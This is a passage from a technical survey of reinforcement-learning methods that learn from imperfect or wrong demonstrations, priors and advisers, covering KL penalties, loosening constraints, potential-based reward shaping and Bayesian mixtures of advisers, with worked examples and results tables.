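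They replaced the penalty with a constraint. The agent maximises its reward, subject to a limit d on the distance between the states and actions it visits and those in the demonstrations. Inside the limit, the demonstrations have no effect. Each update also loosens the limit:

d ← d(1 + ε)

In the worked example, suppose the distance is the share of the time that the agent departs from the demonstrated action. With a penalty of weight λ on this distance, the agent always takes the better action if λ is below 0.8 and never takes it if λ is above 0.8. With a limit of 10% instead, the agent can take the better action one time in ten, for an average reward of 0.28. As the limit rises to 100%, the average reward rises to 1.0.

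The growing limit works as a fallback because the agent eventually learns from the reward alone, though how soon depends on the settings. With ε = 0.002, one of the values that Jing and colleagues tried, a limit that starts at 0.001 takes about 3,500 updates to reach 1. When they kept the limit fixed, a large one made the demonstrations almost irrelevant and a very small one hurt final performance. They also prove that some finite limit always allows the best policy, but this guarantee is weak because very bad demonstrations may need a very large limit.

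They tested the method on six simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, giving the agent a single recording from a partly trained policy. On Ant, where a four-legged robot has to move in a given direction, the scores were:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Partly trained demonstrator | 1,942 |
| PPO, a standard algorithm, without demonstrations | −2,333 ± 2,194 |
| Pretraining on the demonstration | −5,377 ± 1,683 |
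| Fixed penalty | −3,711 ± 795 |
| Penalty that shrinks over time | −117 ± 88 |
| Constraint that loosens over time | 2,646 ± 119 |

Two of the agents with a demonstration had lower average scores than the one without. This looks like negative transfer, but the evidence is not strong because the scores of the agent without demonstrations varied so much. The constrained agent did far better and also beat its demonstrator. Again, the demonstration was a mediocre attempt at the right task, and Jing and colleagues leave demonstrations from other domains to future work.

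Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Policy Optimization from Imperfect Demonstrations*, state an assumption that many such methods need. In every state, the demonstrator's actions must at first be better on average than the untrained agent's. A partly trained demonstrator may well satisfy this assumption, but the prior that stepped left when the goal was on the right would not. Their method trains a separate guiding policy that imitates the demonstrator early on and later learns from the agent's own attempts, while its influence on the agent weakens.

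### Old and new data in the same batch

Another remedy, used by RLPD (Ball et al., 2023), is to put the demonstrations in the replay buffer and leave the loss unchanged. *Fill in the Blanks* explains that RLPD draws half of each training batch from the old data and half from the agent's new experience. In the worked example, the critic would learn that the demonstrated action is worth 0.2, and replaying it more often would not raise that value.

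The even split works poorly if the old data don't fit the task. With 1,000 old steps and 100,000 new ones, the agent replays each old step 100 times as often as each new one. If the old steps came from a robot with a different arm, the recorded movements may be impossible for the new robot, yet they would still make up half of every batch however much the agent practised. DQfD instead replays a step more often when the network's prediction for it was poor, so the share of demonstrations can change during training, though each demonstration step gets a small priority bonus that keeps it in use.

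*Fill in the Blanks* found that half-and-half batches helped little when rewards were sparse, because nearly every step in either half had a reward of zero. Its method, SODA, directly gives the critic a value for each demonstrated state. If a successful demonstration ends T − t steps after a state, that state's value is γ^(T−t). With γ = 0.99, a state 100 steps from the end gets a value of about 0.37 before the reward has spread back to it.

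For a slow but successful demonstration, this value is a lower bound on what the best policy could achieve. The error is fairly harmless because the learner can still discover a better action. In the test of suboptimal demonstrations, the demonstrations came from an agent that completed the task reliably but inefficiently. They slowed learning on one of two simulated tasks and slightly lowered final performance on the other, but the learner still learned both. A standard agent without demonstrations solved neither under sparse reward.

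These recordings were inefficient but still right for the task, and SODA depends on them being right. If the goal had moved, the formula would have given high values to states on the way to the old goal. The agent's failures would have lowered those values, but SODA trains on a batch of demonstrations alongside each batch of new experience, so the recorded values would have kept raising them again.

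### Failed attempts and half-random data

Other recent tests have used worse demonstrations, including outright failures, but the demonstrators were still attempting the task the agent had to learn. None used demonstrations recorded for a different goal, or for a different object as Guo and colleagues did with holes of different shapes.

Cago, the method in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, uses demonstrations mainly as a sequence of states to reach. It counts how often the agent has come close to each state and finds the furthest one with a high enough count, for example 100. It then picks a goal near that state. After reaching the goal, the agent explores further with a policy that copies the demonstrations.

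This worked well when the demonstrations contained noise. On a task of pushing an object with a stick, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with the original recordings, 97% with noisy actions, and 96% when random actions replaced the expert's at a fifth of the steps. In a harder test, 30% or 50% of the demonstrations had failed. Cago still performed well on three tasks, while four other methods that use demonstrations got much worse.

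Cago learns to predict the final goal from the current state. In that test, the experimenters trained this predictor only on successful demonstrations, which they identified from the reward. Failed demonstrations could still supply intermediate goals, but they could not affect the predicted final goal. If every demonstration had led to an old goal, the predictor would have learned the wrong final goal. The policy might then have become very good at reaching it, because Cago rewards the policy for getting close to the goal it is given, not for completing the task.

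Reference-policy methods turn the demonstrations into a policy that proposes actions during training. In one, Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning (IBRL), the agent chooses at each step between the proposal and its own action, taking the one with the higher critic value. This is similar to the Q-filter, except that the comparison decides what the agent does as well as what it learns. Like the Q-filter, it relies on the critic's estimates, which can be wrong. Shen and Sloth (2025), in *Solving Robotics Tasks with Prior Demonstration via Exploration-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the critic overestimated unfamiliar actions, so the agent often passed over useful proposals.

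They changed the comparison to use averages. The reference policy's average is taken only over states in the demonstrations, where the critic should be more accurate, and the agent's is taken over states in its replay buffer. On a simulated drawer-opening task with sparse reward, this raised the final score from 683 to 2,475, and a different learning algorithm raised it further to 3,053. They used only two random seeds.

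Shen and Sloth also tested worse demonstrations on the same drawer. In one dataset, half the data came from a random policy, and in the other, noise disturbed an expert's actions. The agent reached about the same reward with both. Copying the half-random data failed, so they trained the reference policy with a method that also uses the recorded rewards. As with NAC, those rewards helped separate good actions from bad ones. They did not test an agent without demonstrations.

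Averaging makes the choice more stable but less responsive. Suppose the reference policy averages 0.6 over the demonstrated states and the agent averages 0.5 over its own. In the state where the reference policy proposes the action worth 0.2 and the agent has found the one worth 1.0, the agent still follows the reference policy, even if the critic estimates both values correctly. Shen and Sloth warn that the agent might keep selecting a reference policy that behaves badly outside the demonstrated states, because failures there don't change the average the agent checks.

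## A penalty for leaving the pretrained policy

Many agents start from a pretrained policy, often one that copies demonstrations, and improve it through reinforcement learning. Designers commonly add a KL penalty to keep the agent from leaving this policy too quickly. A penalty with a fixed weight can also hold the agent back, as it did in Jing and colleagues' experiments. How much it does so depends mainly on the weight and on the probability the pretrained policy assigns to the right action.

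### The penalty in a single choice

For one choice among several actions, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The first sum is the expected value of the agent's choice. The second is the KL divergence from π₀, the pretrained policy, which acts as the prior. Its unit is the nat, and α sets the price of each nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives

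ln π(a) = ln π₀(a) + Q(a)/α + constant

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent thus multiplies the prior by a factor that grows exponentially with value. The same formula applies to language models trained with a penalty for leaving a reference model, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains.

If π₀(a) is zero, π(a) must also be zero, however valuable the action, because any positive probability would make the penalty infinite. The agent can therefore never learn an action that the prior rules out. This is called the support problem, because the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability.

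Small probabilities are less of an obstacle. Suppose there are two actions, and the right one is worth 1 more than the other but has a prior probability of 1%. The odds of choosing the right action are then (0.01/0.99) exp(1/α). The table compares this agent with one that has a uniform prior. The uniform-prior agent is the baseline because its penalty only discourages predictable behaviour, as some standard algorithms do when learning from scratch.

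| α | Chance of the right action, 1% prior | Chance of the right action, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 88% |
| 0.22 | about 50% | 99% |
| 0.11 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The wrong prior roughly halves the α at which the agent becomes 99% reliable. This threshold depends on the prior through a logarithm, so even a much worse prior has a limited effect here. If the prior gave the right action a probability of one in a million, the agent would still choose that action half the time at an α of about 0.07.

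However, the formula assumes that the agent already knows the Q-values. An agent that starts by following the prior tries the right action once in a hundred attempts in the first case and once in a million in the second. Until it tries that action, it has no evidence that the action is good.

Some methods set α automatically. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, replaced the uniform prior of a standard algorithm with one learned from recordings of other tasks, and adjusted α to keep the divergence near a target. If the prior is wrong, this target limits how far the agent can move away from it. For example, if the target is 1 nat and the prior gives the right action a probability of 1%, the agent can choose that action only about 36% of the time, however much better it is than the alternatives.

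### Mixing several wrong priors

Adding more priors changes little if they are all wrong. If three priors give the right action probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, their average gives it 2%. The agent then chooses that action half the time at an α of about 0.26, compared with 0.22 using the 1% prior alone and 0.29 using the 3% prior alone.

A mixture of priors can do harm even when each prior is right part of the time. *SkillS* (Vezzani, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) trained a simulated humanoid robot to get up from the floor and walk, using a previously trained policy for each half of the task. A KL penalty for deviating from an even mixture of the two policies gave worse results than learning from scratch. The robot needed both policies, but only one at a time, so half of the mixture always came from the one it didn't need.

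Learning how much weight to give each prior can help when some priors don't suit the task. *ASPiRe* (Xu, Veloso and Song, 2022) gives each prior its own KL penalty and trains a network to weight the penalties in every state. The training favours combinations of priors whose actions get high value estimates from the critic. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and one of its three priors was for pushing a box, which the task didn't require. The network gave that prior a low weight, and the robot still learned the task well.

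The weights always add up to 1, though, so the network can shift weight from one prior to another but can't reduce the weight on all of them. Adding penalties is also stricter than averaging priors, because the sum is equivalent to a single penalty for moving away from their geometric mean. Suppose one prior gives the right action a probability of 50% and another gives it one in a million. Their average gives it 25%, but with equally weighted penalties the effective prior is only 0.1%. One confident, wrong prior can therefore nearly rule out an action that the other allows.

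### Adding a small uniform component

A simple remedy for the support problem is to mix in a uniform distribution. With a weight of 0.1, the new prior is

0.9 π₀(a) + 0.1 × uniform

With two actions, the right one now has a prior probability of at least 5%, even if every pretrained policy gives it zero. The penalty for always choosing it is therefore at most ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, where previously it could have been infinite. Under a purely uniform prior, the penalty would be ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, so the wrong guidance adds at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. This limit on the added penalty is the same for any number of actions. Theoretical work often assumes a similar minimum probability. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, requires its prior to give every action at least some fixed positive probability.

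The penalty applies at every step, so it adds up over a long task. In the earlier example, a goal worth 1 lay ten steps to the right. Adding the uniform component to a prior that always steps left gives the right step a probability of 5%, which makes it the same as the bad prior in that example. The penalty for ten right steps is then 30 nats. Even with perfect Q-values, the agent reaches the goal more than half the time only if α is below about 0.03. The uniform component makes the right behaviour learnable in principle, but if the agent explores by following the prior, its chance of finding the goal is as tiny as before.

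Here too, choosing a policy once per attempt works better than choosing one at every step. An agent that used the uniform policy throughout one attempt in ten would reach the goal about once in 10,000 attempts.

A broad prior can weaken a penalty meant to keep the agent from doing things a trusted demonstrator would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that an agent can exploit unusual possibilities that a model of the demonstrator has not confidently excluded. A uniform component gives every action some probability, so it limits the penalty for harmful actions as well as useful ones. The paper recommends a more pessimistic model that asks for help when it is unsure, so people may have to keep supervising it.

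### Confident predictions in unfamiliar states

A pretrained policy can be nearly certain of an action in a state that no demonstration covered. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied this problem in robots with continuous actions, such as the forces applied to a joint. A policy for such a robot usually outputs a mean action μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. If the agent's own mean is μ, the KL penalty includes the term

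(μ − μ₀)² / 2σ₀²

If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1 and 1,250 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The gradient that updates the agent's policy grows by the same factor, so in a state where σ₀ is tiny, the penalty can outweigh anything the critic has learned.

Rudner and colleagues found that a neural network trained to copy demonstrations of a robot hand opening a door had small variance near the recorded states and even smaller variance away from them. Training only fits the network to the recordings, so nothing makes it uncertain elsewhere. The penalty is therefore strongest in unfamiliar states, where σ₀ should ideally be large because the policy has the least basis for its predictions.

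To isolate the effect, they took a policy whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. As they reduced the variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns fell. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance stops the explosion, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards poor actions in unfamiliar states unless the variance rises there. Rudner and colleagues achieved this rise by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as a state gets further from its data. In another door-opening experiment, all the priors had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. Agents with variances from neural networks reached at most 20% success and then got worse, even though the experiment included a minimum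 variance. With the Gaussian process, success rose to nearly 100%.

When actions have a bounded range, mixing a uniform component into the pretrained policy has a different effect from setting a minimum variance. The mixed distribution is almost flat far from the pretrained policy's mean, so the penalty there barely pushes the agent toward that mean. Near the mean, the penalty still pushes the agent toward it, even if the mean is a poor action.

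The demonstrations in these experiments completed the task, although those for the robot hand were not fully optimal. A prior that becomes uncertain away from its data corrects for incomplete demonstrations, but it would not correct for demonstrations of the wrong task, because it remains confident on the recorded states.

### When the demonstrations themselves are poor

Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, describe two ways poor demonstrations can hurt an agent that starts by copying them. The first is a lasting effect of the starting point, which they call primacy bias. They pretrained agents on demonstrations of different quality, then trained them without any penalty, and the agents with worse demonstrations performed worse both at the start of this training and at the end. The second is the effect of the penalty,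 which keeps the agent close to the poor policy it started from.

They support the second point with a theorem. If rewards depend only on states, an agent's average reward per step can differ from the demonstrator's by at most

max|r| × √(2H × KL)

where H is the number of steps and KL is the average divergence per step. This bound is very loose. Two averages can never differ by more than 2 max|r| anyway, so in a task of 1,000 steps the theorem restricts the agent only if the divergence is below 0.002. On one such task, the smallest divergence that Gong and colleagues measured in a trained agent was 0.06.

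Their experiments are better evidence. They varied the weight of the penalty on four simulated tasks: running with a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah), hopping with a one-legged robot (Hopper), moving a robot arm to a point (Reach), and turning an aircraft to a chosen speed and direction. The recordings for the first two tasks came from a policy about a third as good as a well-trained one. The aircraft recordings came from a simple controller that reached only about 20% of the possible goals, and reached them slowly.

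| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reach | Aircraft, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 4,967 | 1,673 | −42.7 | 17% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 5,709 | 2,619 | −41.6 | 16% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 6,690 | 2,642 | −10.4 | 22% |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 7,392 | 2,047 | −2.9 | 36% |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 7,411 | 1,626 | −3.0 | 38% |
| Iterative method, second round | 7,678 | 3,045 | −5.3 | 54% |

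A strong penalty limited improvement on every task, especially Reach. But with the weakest penalty, the Hopper agent ended up slightly worse than the policy it had copied, and its results varied widely between runs. For the aircraft, reducing the weight further, to 0.0001, lowered the success rate to 27%. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) used a planning algorithm as the prior instead of demonstrations, and moderate values also worked best there.

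Gong and colleagues' remedy, iterative regularised policy optimisation, improves the demonstrations themselves. Each round has four steps:

1. A new policy learns to copy the current demonstrations.
2. Reinforcement learning improves it, with a KL penalty for leaving the copied policy.
3. The improved policy records new attempts at the task.
4. Better recordings replace worse ones, and the next round begins.

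For the aircraft, one round increased the number of demonstrations from 10,184 to 24,924 and cut their average length from 282 steps to 125. Passing on the recordings worked better than passing on the improved policy, apparently because a policy that starts afresh doesn't inherit the bias of the first one. The best penalty weight also rose from 0.001 in the first round to 0.1 in later ones, since a stronger penalty becomes useful as the prior improves.

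With a penalty weight of 0.1 in the later rounds, the aircraft's success rate reached 72% by the fourth round. Gong and colleagues used a larger network for the last two rounds, so the better demonstrations may not explain all of that gain. On Reach, simply lowering the penalty weight to 0.01 did better than two rounds of the iterative method.

The method also depends on the first round finding better behavior than the original demonstrations show. If those demonstrations led to an old goal and the reward was sparse, the first round might never succeed, and the next round would start from more recordings of the same mistake.

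### Adjusting trust state by state

A single penalty weight applies equally in every state, but a prior can be right in most states and wrong in a few. *Soft Action Priors* (Centa and Preux, 2023) lets the agent learn a separate weight for each state. The underlying method adds ln π₀(a|s) to the reward, which lowers the reward for actions that are unlikely under the prior. Centa and Preux multiply this term by a weight w(s) between 0 and 1, which the agent adjusts to reduce the critic's prediction error.

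In the single-choice formula, applying this weight is equivalent to raising the prior to the power w. With two actions and a prior of 1%, a weight of 0.3 gives an effective prior of 20%, and a weight of 0 gives 50%, which is the same as having no guidance. The agent can therefore fall back on a uniform prior in exactly the states where the guidance is bad, which it cannot do with ASPiRe. However, if the prior gives an action zero probability, the agent can learn that action only when the weight is exactly 0.

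Centa and Preux tested the method on 1,000 random mazes. For each maze they trained an expert, then replaced its advice in 3, 5 or 10 states with an adversarial policy that favoured the actions the expert valued least. They mostly chose states on or near the best route, which was about ten steps long. With three bad states, the standard methods did worse than learning with no prior, while the adaptive versions still did better. With 5 and 10 bad states, the adaptive versions were also much more robust than the standard methods.

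The learned weights averaged about 0.30 in the corrupted states and between 0.43 and 0.46 elsewhere, so the agent learned to tell good advice from bad, but only weakly. The standard methods in effect use a weight of 1 everywhere, so part of the advantage may come from trusting the prior less in every state. Many states also kept weights close to the starting value of 0.5 because the agent rarely visited them, which is a problem if the bad advice concerns states it has hardly explored.

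Centa and Preux also ran the method on five simulated robots, and it beat learning without a prior on four of them. The priors were the best policies that the standard algorithm had found for the same tasks, so these experiments didn't test badly wrong priors.

### The case for keeping the penalty

Removing the penalty can do serious harm when the pretrained policy is good. The agent's critic often starts with random values, and the policy changes to suit them, forgetting what it learned from the demonstrations before the critic has learned anything useful. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *XQCfD* on 11 simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, usually with 200 expert demonstrations each. On two tasks where the copied policy was already at expert level, the algorithms they compared with their own lost that skill and needed between 100,000 and a million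 steps to regain it.

XQCfD, a method from Palenicek and colleagues, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations and pretrains the critic on them. It then uses reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from the copied policy. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations, as in RLPD. The agents' performance barely dropped when reinforcement learning began. On the can-placing task, the strongest alternatives took about a million more steps to reach the same level. Without the KL penalty, the agent completely lost its initial skill on 6 of the 11 tasks and never learned to do them.

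They argue that a penalty like this need not limit improvement, partly because a policy proportional to π₀ exp(Q/α) has an expected Q-value at least as high as the prior's in every state. This is because the formula moves probability towards actions with higher values. But the guarantee relies on the critic's estimates and is only relative to the prior, so an agent can improve on a terrible prior and still do much worse than one that learned from scratch.

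The other reason is that XQCfD uses a type of network that returns to nearly uniform action probabilities when a state is unlike its training data. In those states the penalty only encourages the agent to explore, as it would when learning from scratch, while near the demonstrations the penalty still protects the copied behaviour. This is the same idea as Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian process, but in a network that can also serve as the agent's starting policy. Replacing this network with a standard one clearly hurt performance on 6 of the 11 tasks.

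The benefits were smaller when the copied policy was weak. On two tasks where that policy succeeded only 20–30% of the time, XQCfD had little advantage over an agent that used the demonstrations only in its training batches, and a smaller α worked better. On the five tasks where the agent did not need the penalty, copying alone had a low success rate. Palenicek and colleagues kept α fixed during training and suggest that future methods could adjust it.

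All the demonstrations came from experts at the task, so the experiments don't show what happens when the guidance is wrong. If the demonstrations were for a different goal on the same map, the network's near-uniform behaviour in unfamiliar states would not help much. The agent would pass through many of the recorded states, where the network would strongly favour the old route.

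## A Bayesian mixture of advisers when every adviser is wrong

An agent with several advisers has to learn which to trust. PRQ-Learning did this by following each old policy and comparing the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2018) compares predictions instead. Each adviser estimates the return the agent can expect from every state. The agent shapes its reward with a weighted mixture of these estimates, and shifts weight towards the advisers whose estimates best match the returns it gets.

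### Why shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

The mixture serves as the potential Φ in potential-based shaping, the method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) and that Guo and colleagues used with their mismatched demonstrations. Over an episode of n steps, with discounting, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

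Neighbouring brackets cancel, which leaves

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

If the last term is zero, the same sum started from any state s shows that shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in s by Φ(s). In the earlier state with actions worth 0.2 and 1.0, an absurd potential of 50 changes these values to −49.8 and −49.0, so the better action is still ahead by 0.8.

The last term is a problem if it isn't zero, because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, and ignoring the previous state's potential, the agent gets 1,000 for entering the first and 110 for entering the second, so it learns to prefer the wrong one. Setting the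 potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even when time runs out, fixes this. Gimelfarb and colleagues don't include this fix in their listed algorithm, although they cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps.

### When the potential changes during learning

Gimelfarb and colleagues state that their mixture preserves the best policy, but they rely on earlier results for changing potentials instead of proving it themselves. Their algorithm keeps the weights fixed during an episode and updates them afterwards, so the terms within each episode cancel as before. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved the more general result that the potential may change at any moment, as long as the agent subtracts the same number when it leaves a state that it added when it arrived.

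A changing potential can still make the agent prefer the worse action for a while. Suppose the better action is worth 1.0 and the worse one 0.2, and the agent learned the first value when the state's potential was 5 and the second after the potential had dropped to 2. The stored values are then 1.0 − 5 = −4.0 and 0.2 − 2 = −1.8, so the worse action looks better until the agent tries the better one again. This should stop once the weights converge, but Gimelfarb and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work.

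The guarantee is also easy to lose. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in a published method that learns a potential for each state-action pair. The amount subtracted then differs between actions, so bad advice can change the best policy. Gimelfarb and colleagues' mixture avoids this flaw because its potentials depend only on the state. Behboudian and colleagues instead let the advice bias the agent's choices directly and gradually reduce that bias to zero.

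### What a wrong potential costs

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's starting Q-values and learning from the ordinary reward. A wrong potential therefore gives the agent wrong starting Q-values, which experience eventually corrects.

Q-learning can take a long time to correct wrong initial values. Suppose an adviser gives a value of 10 to a dead end where the agent never gets any reward. With γ = 0.99, each round of Q-learning updates lowers the values there by only about 1%, even at the largest step size, so they take about 230 rounds to fall to 1. Until then, a goal worth 1 elsewhere has a lower estimated value than the dead end. Guesses that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora warns that the time needed to find a goal may then grow exponentially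 with the size of the problem.

Devlin and Kudenko tested two bad potentials in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. One gave each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. The other was also random but tended to be higher farther from the goal. Agents with either potential learned more slowly than agents without shaping, but they still found the 41-step route.

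Even perfect advice can fail to help if the agent's Q-values start at the wrong level. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the exact optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

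### Learning which adviser to trust

Gimelfarb and colleagues treat each adviser as a hypothesis about the returns. If adviser i is right, the return G that follows a visit to state s should come from a normal distribution with mean Φᵢ(s). The agent estimates the standard deviation σ from the returns it has collected. The evidence for adviser i is then proportional to

eᵢ = exp(−[G − Φᵢ(s)]² / 2σ²)

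One of two ways to turn this evidence into weights is Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that exactly one hypothesis produced all the data and so multiplies the evidence from every observation. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) shows how this can fail, using three overlapping circles. The task is to label the points that lie inside at least two of them. Each circle alone is an imperfect rule, but a majority vote among the three is always right. Averaging eventually puts all the weight on one circle, and would do so even if the error rates were 20% and 19.99%.

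Bayesian model combination, which Gimelfarb and colleagues use, estimates the best mixture of advisers. It assumes that each observation comes from one adviser, drawn at random according to unknown weights, and estimates those weights. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues compared a simple form of combination with Bayesian model averaging on 50 classification data sets in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*. Average accuracy was 83.9% for combination and 81.6% for averaging.

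The exact calculation is too slow, so after each observation Gimelfarb and colleagues replace the agent's belief with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. It has one parameter per adviser, which works like a count of the observations credited to that adviser. Rearranging their formula for the expected weight wᵢ gives

wᵢ ← wᵢ + [wᵢ / (C + 1)] × (eᵢ/ē − 1)

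Here C is the sum of the counts, and ē is the average evidence across the advisers, weighted by the current w. An adviser gains weight if it predicted the return better than this average and loses weight if it did worse. The changes add up to zero. If every adviser's evidence were a thousand times smaller, the weights would change by the same amounts, so they can't show that all the advisers are bad.

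### Tests that always included a good adviser

Gimelfarb and colleagues tried the method on two small tasks, with five advisers in each. In a grid world, the agent collects flags in a set order on a 5-by-5 board and loses a point for every move. In CartPole, it pushes a cart to balance a pole and gains a point for every step the pole stays upright.

| Adviser | Grid world | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
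| First useful one | The exact optimal values | A rule based on the pole's angle |
| Second useful one | An estimate based on the flags collected so far | A small pretrained neural network |
| Zero | 0 in every state | 0 in every state |
| Random | Numbers between −20 and 20 | Numbers between −20 and 20 |
| Inverted | The optimal values with the sign reversed | The network's values with the sign reversed |

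They also trained agents with each adviser alone. The agent with only the zero adviser is the from-scratch baseline, because a potential of zero adds nothing to the reward. They ran every experiment with three learning algorithms, averaging the results over 100 runs for the two simpler ones and 20 for the one with a neural network.

In the grid world, the mixture put most of its weight on the optimal values and learned nearly as well as an agent that had only those values. In CartPole, the angle rule was a better adviser than the network, whose estimates were noisy and biased. Gimelfarb and colleagues conclude that the method sped up learning on both tasks, but they show learning speed only as curves. They also fixed what they call a critical error in their code, *Bayesian Reward Shaping Ensemble Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which had computed the returns for the weight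 update in the wrong order. It is unclear whether the error affected the published curves.

The main gap is that each set contained two useful advisers. In NIPS's reviews of *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Experts* (2018), the third reviewer asked how the method would behave with no good potential at all, or with nine bad ones and one good one. The published experiments include neither case. The same reviewer noted that a mixture can reach the true values only if they lie between the advisers' estimates, and wanted a comparison with other Bayesian methods. The reviewer also doubted that the method converges to the best policy, but withdrew this objection after Gimelfarb and colleagues replied. Another reviewer noted that the advisers were good everywhere or bad everywhere, when in practice one might be right in one part of a task and another elsewhere. The method uses a single set of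 weights for the whole task, so it can't favor different advisers in different parts.

### Belief when no adviser is right

Suppose the true return from a state is 2, one adviser predicts 10, another predicts 6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the agent observes a return of exactly 2, the evidence for the second adviser relative to the first is

exp(−4²/8) / exp(−8²/8) = exp(6) ≈ 400

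One observation favours the second adviser by about 400 to 1, although its prediction is three times too high. Bayesian model averaging would immediately give it 99.8% of the weight. Combination is slower because it counts each observation as only one draw from the mixture. If both counts start at 1, the second adviser's weight rises from a half to about two thirds, and it takes about a hundred such observations to reach 99%. With either method, the agent ends up believing the estimate of 6 and can't go lower, because nonnegative weights that add up to 1 always give a mixture between 6 and 10.

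Statisticians call a set of hypotheses mis-specified if it doesn't contain the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) that, under certain conditions, belief then concentrates around the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Yao explains in *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) that, with a finite list of models, averaging eventually gives the closest one a weight of 1, even if the others are only slightly worse, and the predictions become overconfident. Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that belief may not settle at all. This can happen when two models are equally close to the truth. For example, if noisy returns centre on 2 and the advisers predict 0 and 4, averaging keeps shifting its weight between them. Combining the advisers does much better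 here, because equal weights give a prediction of exactly 2.

The agent has a harder problem than a statistician because its beliefs affect its data. The shaping influences where the agent goes, and the returns it gets there determine the next weights. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such learners and note that their actions sometimes never converge.

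### Adding an adviser that predicts zero

Now add a third adviser that predicts 0 in every state. With a return of 2, the comparison is:

| Prediction | Error | Evidence | Weight after one observation, starting from a third each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.0003 | 25% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.14 | 30% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.61 | 45% |

Each observation favors the new adviser over the one that predicts 6 by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5. If the return is 2 every time, the new adviser ends up with all the weight. The potential is then zero everywhere, so the extra rewards vanish and the agent learns as if it had no guidance. If the returns instead scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 2, the best mixture keeps about a fifth of the weight on the adviser that predicts 6, so the shaping shrinks but doesn't disappear.

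Shaping protects the final policy whatever the advisers predict, but without this neutral adviser to fall back on, the agent can't stop bad advice from slowing its learning. Gimelfarb and colleagues included the zero adviser in both of their tests, but probably as a baseline, since they don't present it as a safeguard.

A neutral adviser also has to gain the most weight in the mixture, which rewards accurate predictions rather than useful guidance. Suppose a state near the goal is worth 2 and a dead end is worth 0. Adviser A predicts 10 and 8, and adviser B predicts 1 and 1.5. A's predictions are far too high, but following them would lead the agent towards the goal, while following B's would lead it towards the dead end. With the same noise as before, one return from each state, equal to its true value, favours B over A by about six million to one and over the neutral adviser by about 1.1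 to 1.

The agent can also reject a good adviser too early. A correct adviser predicts what the best policy would earn, but the agent checks these predictions against its own returns while it is still bad at the task. If reward comes only at the goal, an untrained agent gets 0 every time, so the neutral adviser predicts perfectly and can displace a good adviser before the agent ever reaches the goal. This problem probably didn't show up in the grid world because the agent loses a point with every move there. A clumsy agent's returns are therefore very low, and they usually lie closest to the optimal values, which are the lowest of the useful predictions. The first reviewer had asked for tests with sparse rewards, which would have been more revealing.

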